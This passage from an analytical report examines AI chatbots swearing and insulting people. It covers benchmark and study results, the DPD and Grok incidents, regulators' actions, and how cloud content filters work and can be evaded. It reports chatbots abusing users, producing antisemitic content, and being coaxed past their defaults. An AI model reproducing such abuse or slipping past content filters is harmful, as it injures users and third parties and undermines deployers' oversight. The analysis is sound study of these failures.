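| Qwen2.5-14B | 19% | 35% | 25% | 28% | 33% | 60% | 56% | 51% |
| Phi-3-small | 21% | 40% | 30% | 33% | 44% | 47% | 40% | 32% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 24% | 51% | 40% | 50% | 57% | 73% | 76% | 74% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33% | 50% | 40% | 53% | 34% | 68% | 59% | 72% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67% | 82% | 79% | 74% | 72% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
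| Llama-3.1-70B | 48% | 65% | 64% | 61% | 52% | 77% | 72% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B, version 2 | 72% | 91% | 90% | 90% | 86% | 88% | 91% | 78% |
| Average of 13 models | 46% | 64% | 60% | 63% | 62% | 74% | 72% | 70% |

Every model complied least often when the swear word was English. Patel and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on fewer examples of swear words from other languages, especially Indian ones, and so often failed to recognise them as offensive. The models complied more often on average when the researchers wrote the Indian words in the Latin alphabet, though the difference in Marathi was only about one percentage point.

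The effect of tone supports their explanation. About half of the requests were cheerful, and the rest were critical or frustrated. With English swear words, the 13 models complied with 7,588 cheerful requests and 8,812 critical ones. With Marathi words, they complied with 14,585 cheerful requests and 11,632 critical ones. A swear word is out of place in a letter of thanks. A model should therefore have been more likely to leave it out if it recognised the word, but might otherwise have treated it as a nickname or a term of praise.

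Formal requests did not consistently lead to more swearing in Patel and colleagues' test, although they report that they did and conclude that models mistake formality for ethical compliance. They compared the numbers of answers, but the test had more than twice as many formal requests as informal ones. For English swear words, the compliance rate across all 13 models was 47% for formal requests and 44% for informal ones. Informal requests had the higher rate in Spanish (67% against 63%) and Hindi (65% against 60%).

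The evidence for their claim that models are becoming safer is also mixed. Llama-3.1-70B complied less often than Llama-3-70B, but Mistral-7B's compliance with English swear words rose from 56% in its first version to 72% in its second, then fell only to 62% in its third. Larger models weren't consistently stricter either. The larger of the two Qwen models complied about half as often as the smaller one in English, while Llama-3-70B complied twice as often as Llama-3-8B.

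### Is compliance a failure?

A more basic objection to SweEval is that a model may be right to comply. If an adult wants a swear word in a complaint about a broken oven, the complaint is theirs and they can decide how angry it should sound. Under OpenAI's rules, an explicit request like this outranks the guideline against swearing, so refusing would be a mistake, although SweEval would count the refusal as harmless.

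The objection is weaker for some of the other requests. In one, a shopper wants to call a stranger by an insult, which is abuse of a person as well as profanity. Others involve teaching a baby or small child, and the models included the English swear word in between 5 and 56 of 100 such answers. A good assistant might at least question those requests. But for ordinary emails and complaints, compliance is an override of the default, and a high rate of compliance doesn't show that anyone can defeat a filter.

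Patel and colleagues had companies in mind, and a company may well want an assistant that never swears. It could ban swearing in the system prompt, but SweEval doesn't test users' requests against such a ban, so it doesn't measure how often users would get past one. A model that complied with 70% of requests in a chat without a ban might follow a company's ban perfectly, and one that usually refused might be easy to persuade to break it.

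The score also counts irrelevant answers as harmless, so a model can look safer because it misunderstands requests. Suppose one model complies with 60 requests out of 100 and refuses 40, while another complies with 50, refuses 20 and misunderstands 30. The second would look safer because it complied with 50% of requests rather than 60%, although it refused half as often. This could distort comparisons between languages if a model is more likely to misunderstand a request containing an unfamiliar word.

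A better test would include requests that permit swearing and system prompts that forbid it. It would count a refusal as an error when swearing was allowed, and swearing as an error when it was forbidden. It would report misunderstood requests separately.

### ChatGPT in a parking dispute

Tantucci and Culpeper (2026), in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, studied what happens when insults build up over a conversation. Their research led to the news in April that ChatGPT mirrored abuse in heated arguments. They give the version as "ChatGPT 4.0 (1.2025.203)", but the number in parentheses looks like a release of the app, so it doesn't clearly identify the model. ChatGPT had already reached version 5 when they wrote the paper.

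The researchers used transcripts of five real arguments over parking spaces, which people had filmed and posted on YouTube. *Impoliteness reciprocity online* (Culpeper, Tantucci and Field, 2025) had examined whether people match one another's rudeness, and the researchers reused its transcripts and scoring formula. At each point in an argument, they gave ChatGPT the latest remark and everything said before it, asked for the most plausible response by a particular speaker, and then asked ChatGPT to explain its choice.

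They scored each response for impoliteness with the formula

I = 2C + W + P + L

where C is the number of conventional insulting or threatening phrases, W is the number of impolite words, P is 1 if the insult is aimed at "you", and L is the length of the response on a scale where 0 is average. In one example, a man threatens to have a driver arrested if she touches him. His remark contains one conventional threat (2 points), addresses her as "you" (1 point) and has 20 words (1.9 points), so it scores 4.9.

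The length term can make a polite reply score higher than an insult. "Idiot!" would get 3 points for its content and lose 1.3 for its length, leaving 1.7, while a polite 24-word explanation would score 2.6 for length alone. A plain "No" scored −1.3 because it was so short. The formula gives no points for sarcasm or other implied insults, which the researchers counted separately.

| Measure | People | ChatGPT |
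|---|---|---|
| Average impoliteness score | 1.57 | 1.04 |
| Impolite words per turn | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Turns with an implied insult | 9% | 27% |

ChatGPT was less openly rude than the people it replaced, but three times as likely to imply an insult. When a passer-by criticised a driver's parking, the driver asked what business it was of theirs. The real passer-by replied with a string of obscenities. ChatGPT replied, "I'm just pointing it out—it's called being considerate", which implies that the driver isn't. Tantucci and Culpeper think implying insults let ChatGPT retaliate while avoiding the words its training discourages.

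Because implied insults don't affect the main score, the gap between ChatGPT and people may be smaller than it looks. The researchers cite work by Culpeper suggesting that unconventional insults can offend more than conventional ones. ChatGPT was also sometimes ruder than the people. When a woman joined one argument by asking, "Could you move please?", ChatGPT had her say something much more sarcastic.

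ChatGPT's impoliteness rose by an average of 0.08 points per turn, with a 95% credible interval of 0.01 to 0.14, so a small increase is likely but its size is uncertain. Later in the disputes, its replies included swearing, an insult about a man's glasses and a threat to scratch a car with a key.

The researchers conclude that the growing conversation gradually overrode ChatGPT's safeguards. But the human remarks also tended to get ruder as the arguments went on, so ChatGPT may have been responding only to the latest one. Someone could test this by giving ChatGPT only the latest remark and a short description of the scene. If its replies became just as rude, the accumulated insults would not be the cause.

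Tantucci and Culpeper say that ChatGPT matched the impoliteness of the remarks it answered about as closely as people did. The estimated difference was 0.10 points, but the interval ran from −0.44 to 0.65, so the data are also compatible with a sizeable difference. ChatGPT's explanations of its replies don't establish why it wrote them. It said, for instance, that mocking a threat would shift the exchange towards ridicule, but a model can write a plausible explanation of a reply even if it didn't produce the reply that way.

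### Speaking for an angry person

The Lancaster results are mostly evidence of context overriding the default against swearing. The researchers asked ChatGPT what an angry person would plausibly say, which is close to asking for dialogue in a play, and OpenAI's rules allow swearing in that kind of context. At times, ChatGPT asked them to confirm that the material was for academic research and not meant to cause harm. A threat to scratch a car is also less serious in a predicted line of dialogue than in a message to a real driver.

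Lancaster University's announcement of the study, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, claims that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge", but the experiment can't show that because nobody in the transcripts had insulted ChatGPT. The researchers cite a 2025 study by Quan and Chen in which ChatGPT became less engaged, but not clearly impolite, when users were rude to it directly. That study used artificial insults, so its results may not apply to real quarrels, but its setup is closer to a bank customer swearing at an assistant.

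Tantucci and Culpeper call the conflict between imitating people and behaving morally the "AI moral dilemma", and consider it hardly solvable. When a model writes dialogue, providers can largely avoid the conflict by letting characters be rude while keeping the model's own replies polite. This is harder when the model plays a character in conversation, because the character's lines are also the model's replies to the user. A deployer can also choose a rude voice for all of a product's users, as xAI has done with tone instructions for Grok.

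To find out whether ChatGPT itself retaliates, researchers could give it the same arguments in two ways. In one version, it would write the next line for the driver, as in the Lancaster study. In the other, the user would direct the remarks of the driver's opponent at ChatGPT, which would answer as itself. If it swore only when writing for the driver, the role would explain the swearing, but if it also swore at the user, who hadn't asked for that, the default would have failed.

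## DPD, Grok and the instructions of the company that runs a chatbot

A persona or a quarrel changes the tone of one conversation, but a company that edits its chatbot's system prompt changes the tone for all its users and may not tell them. The delivery firm DPD and Elon Musk's company xAI both blamed an update after their chatbots swore or insulted people, but only xAI said which instructions were at fault.

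### One file in front of every conversation

Each time a user sends a message, the deployer's software gives the model the system prompt followed by the conversation so far. An employee who edits the prompt therefore affects the next reply to every user without changing the model's weights.

In the invented example below, one instruction multiplies the odds of a rude reply by 10 and another divides them by 10.

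| Conversation | No instruction | Looser instruction | Tighter instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Quarrel | 10% | 53% | 1.1% |

If the chatbot answers a million ordinary questions a day, the looser instruction adds about 8,900 rude replies, even if users behave as before. In a quarrel, it makes a rude reply more likely than not. A company that tests a new prompt only on ordinary questions could easily miss this. The effect of real instructions is less uniform. For instance, an instruction to match the user's tone would have little effect in a polite conversation but a large one in a quarrel.

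Tightening a chatbot's instructions can also cause trouble. In February 2025, xAI's chatbot, Grok, briefly withheld results saying that Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who, he said, had changed the prompt without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). If he was right, a single employee could stop Grok from repeating criticism of xAI's owner to any user.

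### DPD's chatbot in January 2024

Ashley Beauchamp, a classical musician from London, tried to track down a parcel through DPD's support chatbot. Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer* reports that he got nowhere and became frustrated. He then tested what the chatbot could do by asking for a joke and then for poems. A few replies later, according to JOE, it was "happy to swear". Fortune (2024) quotes its answer, which began with the F-word and included a promise to be as helpful as possible, "even if it means swearing". The chatbot also called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world.

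According to IBTimes UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears*, Beauchamp asked for a poem about "a chatbot who can't do anything", with no mention of DPD. The chatbot added the name DPD for the useless chatbot and an ending in which everyone celebrates its shutdown. The name probably came from the system prompt, since a company normally tells its support chatbot whom it works for.

More than a million people saw Beauchamp's post within 24 hours. In a statement printed by Barrhead News, DPD said it had successfully used an AI element in its chat for a number of years, alongside human customer service. It said an error had occurred after a system update the day before, and that it had immediately disabled the AI element and was updating it. Gregory (2024) confirms in *Delivery firm’s AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company* that only part of the chatbot service went offline.

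In its statement, DPD didn't identify the model, give the wording of the system prompt or say what change caused the error. The update might have deleted an instruction against swearing. It might also have replaced an older kind of chatbot with a language model, since DPD's AI element had been running for years and ChatGPT had been public for only 14 months. Or the prompt might have forbidden swearing all along, and the model swore anyway. The older version might also have sworn if a customer had asked.

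The chatbot insulted only DPD, the company that ran it. Nobody outside DPD can say whether Beauchamp's request was an ordinary override or a very easy evasion, because that depends on whether the company's prompt forbade swearing.

### Grok's insults in Hindi

Grok can insult people in front of a much larger audience, because anyone on the social network X can mention @grok in a post and get a public reply.

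In March 2025 an X user asked Grok for a list of the "10 best mutuals" (accounts that follow each other). According to Deccan Herald (2025), Grok didn't answer, the user posted harsh comments, and Grok then replied in Hindi with slang and abuse. Other users soon provoked similar replies.

Unnamed sources told PTI that India's IT ministry was in touch with X to find out why Grok was using abusive Hindi slang (*IT Ministry examining issue of Grok using Hindi slang abuses*, 2025). The Wire reported that the ministry had sent no formal notice. Officials were trying to decide whether the user who provoked such replies, the company that made the model or the platform that published them was responsible. Musk controlled both the company that made Grok and the platform.

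Grok may simply have imitated the user's tone, or xAI may have told it to. Outsiders couldn't check, because xAI published Grok's system prompts only after another incident in May, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

### The instructions behind the July episode

In early July 2025 Grok produced two kinds of offensive output. Some replies, especially to Turkish and Polish users, swore or insulted politicians. Others repeated antisemitic tropes and praised Adolf Hitler. A profanity filter might have missed much of this hate speech.

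xAI blamed the system prompt, not the underlying model. By its account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. They changed how the @grok account interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which means removing one part of a system at a time to see whether the behaviour changes. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the three instructions that xAI identified:

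- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct".
- It should understand "the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect that in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the response engaging.

None of the three lines mentions swearing, insults or any ethnic or religious group. The first allows Grok to offend people. The second lets the tone of a post determine how offensive the reply is, so, as The Decoder explains, Grok mirrored even extremist posts. The third gives Grok a reason to join in instead of refusing. A company could put the second or third line into the prompt of a harmless product, so reading each line separately wouldn't have revealed the danger. xAI didn't publish figures for how much each line contributed.

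On 9 July, Musk put more emphasis on the users, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and that xAI was dealing with the problem. The two explanations are compatible, since an instruction to reflect the tone of a post makes a chatbot easier to lead. But xAI's own instructions had loosened the default, by accident if its account is right, and the users hadn't defeated a filter.

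By the evening of 8 July, Grok's account had deleted some posts it called "inappropriate", after complaints from X users and the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. xAI also froze the account, although KEYT reported that people could still talk to Grok in its private tab. xAI later apologised, removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

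### What xAI's account leaves out

The update that xAI blamed can't explain all of Grok's offensive posts. It was live for 16 hours and reached Poland at about 8 a.m. on Tuesday 8 July, but Agence Europe reports that Grok had already produced conspiracy theories about Jews and the media over the weekend.

xAI had changed the prompt before the weekend was over, apparently on purpose. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) describes new instructions that told Grok to assume some information from the media was biased, after Musk had criticised its answers. The Polish minister for digital affairs, Krzysztof Gawkowski, pointed to an instruction not to hesitate to make politically incorrect statements. When a Polish fact-checker asked Grok about its behaviour, it blamed an update from Musk on the Friday. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the date fits.

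The episode probably had two stages: deliberate changes around the weekend, then the accidental return of older instructions on Monday night. xAI's apology covers the second stage much better than the first.

A model can share the blame with its prompt. An instruction can only bring out text that the model is capable of writing, and models differ in how readily they follow instructions, as the Chinese models did when told to play dictators. Researchers could test xAI's explanation by giving several models the three instructions and the same hostile posts. If only Grok produced hate speech, its training would be partly responsible.

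In a lawsuit described in Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), former xAI engineer Devin Kim claims that the company fired him in September 2025 for complaining about safety, just before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, he says he had warned that Grok would promote discrimination if it was released without proper guardrails, and that the July episode proved him right. These are one side's allegations, and xAI hadn't commented on them when the article appeared.

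### Turkey's two court orders

Turkish users had asked Grok about political and religious figures and received vulgar answers. On 9 July the Ankara 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace restricted access to some of Grok's content. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that the grounds were insults to President Erdoğan, Atatürk (the founder of the republic) and religious values. Ankara's chief prosecutor also opened an investigation.

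The order covered only about 50 posts, according to the legal scholar Yaman Akdeniz in Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). Bianet, a Turkish news site, overstated its scope by calling it a nationwide ban on Grok. Blocking individual posts can't achieve much against a chatbot, which can write a similar insult as soon as another user asks.

A second order, in September 2025, covered Grok's whole X account, this time on grounds of national security and public order, which Bianet describes as a common justification for access bans in Turkey. When Bianet reported the order, X hadn't enforced it, and nobody had implemented the July order either. *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* (Nazli, 2025) also reports that the account was still accessible from Turkey on 11 September. Even full enforcement would have stopped only Grok's replies to posts, because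 the order didn't cover the chatbot built into X. It is unclear whether anyone has enforced either order since then.

### Poland's complaint and the European Commission

Grok had also insulted Polish politicians, including the prime minister, Donald Tusk, according to Reuters' *Poland to report Musk's chatbot Grok to EU for offensive comments* (2025). Heise's *Anti-Semitic attacks by X-KI Grok* reports that Gawkowski complained of antisemitism and erratic replies full of swear words in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology. He argued that the harm was "by design". He also warned that Poland could ban X, according to PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model*.

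Gawkowski asked the Commission to act under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The law doesn't set a standard of politeness, so his complaint about swearing was likely to count for less than his complaint about antisemitism.

The Commission moved slowly. In September 2025 it sent X a request for information about Grok's antisemitic output, PPC Land reports. In November a Commission spokesperson called hate speech on Grok "appalling", according to Reuters' *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok* (2025). In January 2026, after X users had made Grok produce sexualised pictures of real people, the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. The same spokesperson said that suspending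 Grok would be a last resort, according to TVN24's *Elon Musk na cenzurowanym. "Jest to nielegalne i nie do przyjęcia"*.

The formal investigation began on 26 January. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the Commission will examine whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. The announcement gives manipulated sexual images as its example of illegal content, and mentions neither swearing nor insults to politicians. Gawkowski nevertheless said the Commission had acted at Poland's request, according to Do Rzeczy's *„Miliony seksualizowanych obrazów”. Wicepremier uderza w Muska*. His complaint may have helped, but the investigation opened more than six months after it, during a different scandal.

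The investigation had not produced a decision by early December 2026. Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok as a potential risk. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* lists that fine and one against the shopping platform Temu as the only two under the law so far, so Poland's complaint has not led to any penalty for Grok's swearing or antisemitism.

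| Authority | What it objected to | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's IT ministry | Abuse and slang in Hindi | Questioned X informally in March 2025 | No formal notice at the time |
| Turkish courts | Insults to Erdoğan, Atatürk and religious values, then a threat to public order | Restricted about 50 posts in July 2025 and the whole account in September | X had enforced neither order by 11 September 2025 |
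| Polish government | Swearing, insults to politicians and antisemitism | Complained to the Commission in July 2025 | No penalty for Grok by early December 2026 |
| European Commission | Illegal content, chiefly sexual images | Opened a formal investigation in January 2026 | No decision by early December 2026 |

### Published prompts and optional modes

xAI still publishes system prompts for Grok's chat assistant and for its account on X. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a summary from 2026, describes the files as templates, which are texts with gaps that software fills in for each request. This is more than some rivals offered in July 2025, when, according to Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published no system prompts for their most advanced models.

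But a published prompt isn't necessarily the one in use. Willison searched the history of xAI's files for the line about offending politically correct people and didn't find it. xAI was copying its prompts to the public collection by hand, so he recommended that it publish each new version automatically. Even that might not have revealed the July mistake, because the old instructions came in through other code. To be sure which instructions the model was given, xAI would have to record the complete text it receives, including anything the software inserts.

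Optional modes give users some of the deployer's control. In February 2025 xAI added an "unhinged" voice to Grok's app, which swore at people who had selected it. Each such mode needs its own instructions, which are added to the start of a user's conversations only if that user selects that mode. Users who pick the voice have chosen to override the default, so they can't reasonably complain that it swears. In July 2025, by contrast, xAI had set the tone of the @grok account, and people reading its replies couldn't change it.

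### People who didn't choose the setting

Many people like a chatbot that talks back. DW reports that Grok became popular in India in March 2025, when people asked it about cricket, Bollywood, politicians' education and whether politicians' claims were true. When asked, Grok said the opposition leader, Rahul Gandhi, was more honest than the prime minister, Narendra Modi, and it told its critics that it wasn't afraid of anyone. A more cautious chatbot might have declined to answer. Companies and governments can also misuse filters meant to prevent offence, as xAI's change in February 2025 and Turkey's laws against insulting the president suggest.

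This is a good argument for letting a chatbot criticise powerful people, but a weaker one for letting it swear at them. Grok's answer about Gandhi didn't need a swear word. A deployer can write separate instructions about political opinions and language, and relax only the one about opinions.

The argument for letting a chatbot swear is that the user chooses it, and an adult who uses a foul-mouthed assistant in private harms nobody. On X, the person who summons Grok also makes that choice for everyone who reads the thread and for anyone the reply is about. The instruction to reflect the tone of a post made this worse, because it let the most abusive person in a thread decide how Grok would speak to everyone else.

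Gawkowski told a radio station that "freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence", according to Amwal Al Ghad's *Poland*. This distinction doesn't settle the matter, since humans wrote Grok's instructions and other humans wanted to read its replies. But it weakens the idea that a politician should tolerate abuse from a chatbot as part of public debate. Unlike a citizen who swears at Tusk to express an opinion, Grok could produce the same insult for thousands of users who had only asked a question.

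A setting that the user controls doesn't protect other people when the output is about them. The people whose photographs Grok altered into sexual images had no say. Vergnolle argues that xAI had removed its guardrails, or never built them, partly to seem "edgy". Sexual images do far more harm than swearing, but a vulgar joke about a named colleague also targets someone who had no say in the setting.

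The objection is therefore mainly to rude replies in public and to abuse of people outside the conversation. A deployer could address much of it by offering vulgar modes in private chat and keeping public replies polite, even in rude threads. xAI can treat the two separately, as it did when it froze Grok's X account but left the private tab running. Keeping public replies polite would prevent some harmless fun, since friends who enjoy insulting each other in public couldn't invite Grok to join in. But it would be hard for the software to distinguish their banter from harassment, and an instruction to reflect the tone of the post doesn't require it to do so.

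## Filters supplied with cloud models and their default settings

Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Salesforce supply filters that check text separately from the model, so a company that rents a cloud model doesn't have to rely on the system prompt alone to keep its chatbot polite. The filters differ in what they look for and whether they are switched on from the start, but none blocks ordinary swearing in a chatbot's replies by default.

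### What is on by default

The table compares the filters using descriptions from Microsoft in June 2026, AWS's *Create your guardrail* in July, and Google's *Safety settings* and Salesforce's *Toxicity Scoring with Models API* in October. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out models through a service called Bedrock and calls a set of filters a guardrail. An API is the connection through which a deployer's software sends text to a model. The table leaves out separate checks for attempts to defeat a model's safety training.

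| | Azure OpenAI (Microsoft) | Gemini API (Google) | Bedrock Guardrails (AWS) | Models API (Salesforce) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | On, blocks at medium severity | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later models | Off until the deployer sets up a guardrail | On, but only scores replies |
| Categories | Hate and fairness, sexual, violence, self-harm | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit, dangerous | Hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct | Hate, identity, violence, physical harm, sexual content, profanity |
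| Levels | Four levels of severity | Four levels of probability | Four levels of confidence | A score from 0 to 1, and a yes-or-no flag |
| Profanity | Optional word list | Not an adjustable category | Optional word list | A category |
| Who may switch off blocking | Customers with Microsoft's approval | Any deployer | The deployer, unless its organisation enforces a guardrail | Nobody needs to, because the service doesn't block |

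In July 2024, Google's filter blocked text with a medium or high probability of harm by default. By November 2025, Google had changed the default for its newer stable models to blocking nothing. Google now says the extra filters are off because of the model's "inherent safety". It still blocks some content whatever the settings, such as material that endangers children. But a Gemini chatbot with the default settings depends on its training and system prompt to stay polite, and xAI's experience with Grok shows that a bad system prompt can quickly undo that politeness.

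Any Azure customer can change the severity at which Microsoft's filters act, but needs approval to turn them off or set them to flag text without blocking it. As of December 2025, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, only "managed customers" could apply for this approval, and nobody could become one. A new customer who wanted dialogue for a violent crime drama could therefore loosen the filters but not turn them off.

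Salesforce's service returns each reply with a toxicity flag and a score for each category, including profanity, and the deployer's own software decides whether to show the reply. In a sample response in Salesforce's *Access Models API with Apex*, a story set in San Diego has a profanity score of 0. The service would still return a reply that scored 0.9. Salesforce also warns that text without a flag may still be toxic.

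### The same word for opposite settings

Microsoft sorts text by severity. Its example of low severity in the hate category is "I hate you! You are so stupid", which the default filter lets through. A claim that old people shouldn't be hired counts as medium, and the filter blocks it. The border between low and medium isn't entirely clear, because Microsoft's definition of medium includes insults to individuals, which seems to cover "You are so stupid" too.

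Bedrock sorts text by how confident its classifier is that the text is harmful. The filter is strictest when set to "high", which blocks text that the classifier considers harmful with low, medium or high confidence, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. On Azure, a threshold of "high" is the most permissive ordinary setting, because it blocks only the most severe text.

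| Setting | What Azure blocks | What Bedrock blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low, medium and high severity | High confidence only |
| Medium | Medium and high severity | Medium and high confidence |
| High | High severity only | Low, medium and high confidence |

A programmer who moves a product from one service to the other and copies the word "high" will therefore reverse the intended setting. Microsoft recommends starting with a restrictive filter and relaxing it later, but confusingly describes this as beginning with "higher severity thresholds" and adjusting them downward. Taken literally, that would mean starting with the most permissive setting and making it stricter.

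Google filters the same family of models differently in two of its services. The Gemini API considers only the probability that text is harmful. Google Cloud, the company's service for businesses, also scores severity and by default blocks a reply if either score reaches the threshold, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. If the threshold were set to block only high scores, the Gemini API would allow a veiled threat with a low probability score and a high severity score, but Google Cloud would block it.

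One of Google Cloud's code samples shows that a blocked reply can be harmless. The system prompt tells Gemini to be as mean as possible, and the user asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. With every filter at its strictest setting, the harassment filter scores the reply 0.72 for probability of harassment and 0.31 for severity. Google classes both scores as medium, so the filter blocks the reply and the user gets no text. The middle setting would also have blocked it, but the most permissive one would not have.

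Google defines harassment as targeting another individual, so insulting the universe shouldn't count. The block looks like a false positive, although the sample doesn't show the blocked reply and Gemini might have insulted the user as well. In another sample with the same request and an older Gemini model, the probability of harassment was 0.0003 and nothing was blocked. The two models presumably wrote different lists. Even with the same model, a filter can block one reply to a request and allow the next, because a model usually draws its words at random.

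Google Cloud doesn't change a model version's filter after release, so a deployer's tests stay valid for longer than scores from Perspective API did. But Bedrock's profanity list changes continually.

### One reply on its way to the customer

Suppose the bank from earlier examples runs its assistant on Bedrock, using a guardrail with a strict insult filter, the ready-made profanity list, and masking for phone numbers. The customer whose card has failed types "what the hell is wrong with you people".

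1. **Prompt check.** Bedrock compares the message with every policy in the guardrail at the same time, which AWS says reduces the delay. If "hell" is on the profanity list, the guardrail blocks the message, and the customer gets a fixed refusal instead of help. The bank can avoid this by applying the list only to replies.
2. **Generation.** If the message passes, the model writes a reply.
3. **Output check.** Bedrock checks the reply against the policies that the bank has chosen for output. It doesn't check the model's reasoning, so a product that shows customers the reasoning could show them the kind of swearing that Vals counted in 2026.
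4. **Result.** Bedrock returns the reply unchanged, masks part of it, or replaces it with a message the bank wrote in advance.

Bedrock can mask personal information, for example by replacing a phone number with a placeholder and keeping the rest of the reply, but it can't mask swear words. Its profanity filter can only block a reply or report what it found, as AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* explains. A bank that wanted to replace swear words with asterisks would have to write its own code to do so. The filter also looks for exact matches, so it has the same limits as any word list.

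An annotation is a report attached to a reply that the filter lets through. On Azure, it can show how severe any hate in the text is and whether the profanity list found a match. The bank can use annotations to count how many replies a stricter filter would have blocked, without inconveniencing customers during the test. Annotations protect people from rude replies only if the bank's software acts on them.

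Microsoft estimates that each filter check adds 50 to 100 milliseconds, so checking both the prompt and the reply would add about 100 to 200 milliseconds. A customer would hardly notice that in a conversation, but it could matter in a system that calls a model many times for one task. When the filter blocks a reply, Azure still charges for the tokens the model had already written.

If a bank has turned on Bedrock's logs of requests and replies, blocked text still appears there in full. Employees can use the logs to find out why the filter blocked it, but they may also have to read the abuse that the filter kept from the customer.

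### When the customer sees the reply being written

Many chatbots stream their replies, showing the text as the model writes it. A filter that waits for the complete reply would prevent this, but one that checks each word separately would miss insults that depend on several words. For example, "You are a complete" could begin an insult or a compliment, depending on the next word.

Bedrock and Azure both buffer streamed replies by default. The service holds back each chunk of text, checks it, and releases it only if it passes, so the customer sees the reply arrive in blocks instead of word by word. If an insult comes late in the reply, the customer will already have read the harmless beginning.

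Both services also have an asynchronous mode, which sends the text immediately and checks it in the background. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, customers may see inappropriate text before the check finishes and Bedrock blocks the rest. Bedrock can't mask personal information in this mode.

Azure guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. That is about 170 English words, or roughly 40 seconds of reading at 250 words a minute, so a short reply could finish before the filter flags it. When the signal arrives, the deployer's software has to remove the text from the screen, but the customer may already have read it or taken a screenshot.

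Microsoft recommends the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal programming tools and creative writing, and the buffered mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, such as the bank's. But a programmer can come across the asynchronous mode only as a fix for slow text. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the programming toolkit AI SDK, passes on users' suggestion to switch to it when Azure's replies arrive in big chunks. Sending the text in chunks lets the filter check it before the customer sees it.

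### Guard models and written policies

Azure's main filter is a group of classifiers that sort text into fixed categories and severity levels. A deployer can change the threshold but can't instruct the classifiers to allow, for example, insults between two characters in a play. A guard model can take such instructions into account because its input includes a written policy along with the text.

Meta published the policy and training method for Llama Guard, the guard model it released in December 2023. The model receives a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to judge the latest message. It answers "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories the message falls under. The probability that the first word of the answer is "unsafe" can serve as a score. If the model gives "unsafe" a logit of 2 and "safe" a logit of 1, softmax turns them into probabilities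 of 0.73 and 0.27. A filter would block this message at a threshold of 0.5 but allow it at 0.8.

The original policy had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Meta's staff labelled about 14,000 prompts and replies according to this policy and used them to train a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

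A model trained this way might memorise the six categories and ignore the list it receives. Meta therefore removed categories from the list in some training examples. If a message fell only under the removed categories, the correct answer changed to "safe". The model had to use the list to get these examples right, which also made it easier to adapt to a different policy later.

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that reason about a policy the deployer supplies at run time before giving a verdict. A bank could forbid every swear word except in a quotation from a customer's complaint, and a comedy app could use the same model to forbid only insults aimed at the user. OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate, and that the reasoning takes extra time and computing power.

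Fixed categories suit a service that checks huge numbers of messages against the same rules. A written policy is more useful when the rules change often or depend on context, but it must be well written. For example, a policy that says only "No offensive language" gives the guard model no clear basis for deciding whether the assistant may say "damn".

### Missed toxicity and false alarms

In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026), AWS repeats its claim that Guardrails can help block up to 88% of harmful text and images. This figure is a maximum, so the rate for insults in customer service could be much lower. The announcement also doesn't give a false-alarm rate, which readers need to judge the filter because one that blocked every message would stop all harmful content but be useless.

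Test data also need to resemble what people send to chatbots. The 2023 ToxicChat dataset contains about 10,000 messages that users sent to a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot. About 7% were toxic, and about 2% were attempts to defeat the chatbot's safety training. Classifiers trained on social media comments did badly on these messages. A user who wants an offensive joke may ask for it politely, so the request can look unlike an abusive comment.

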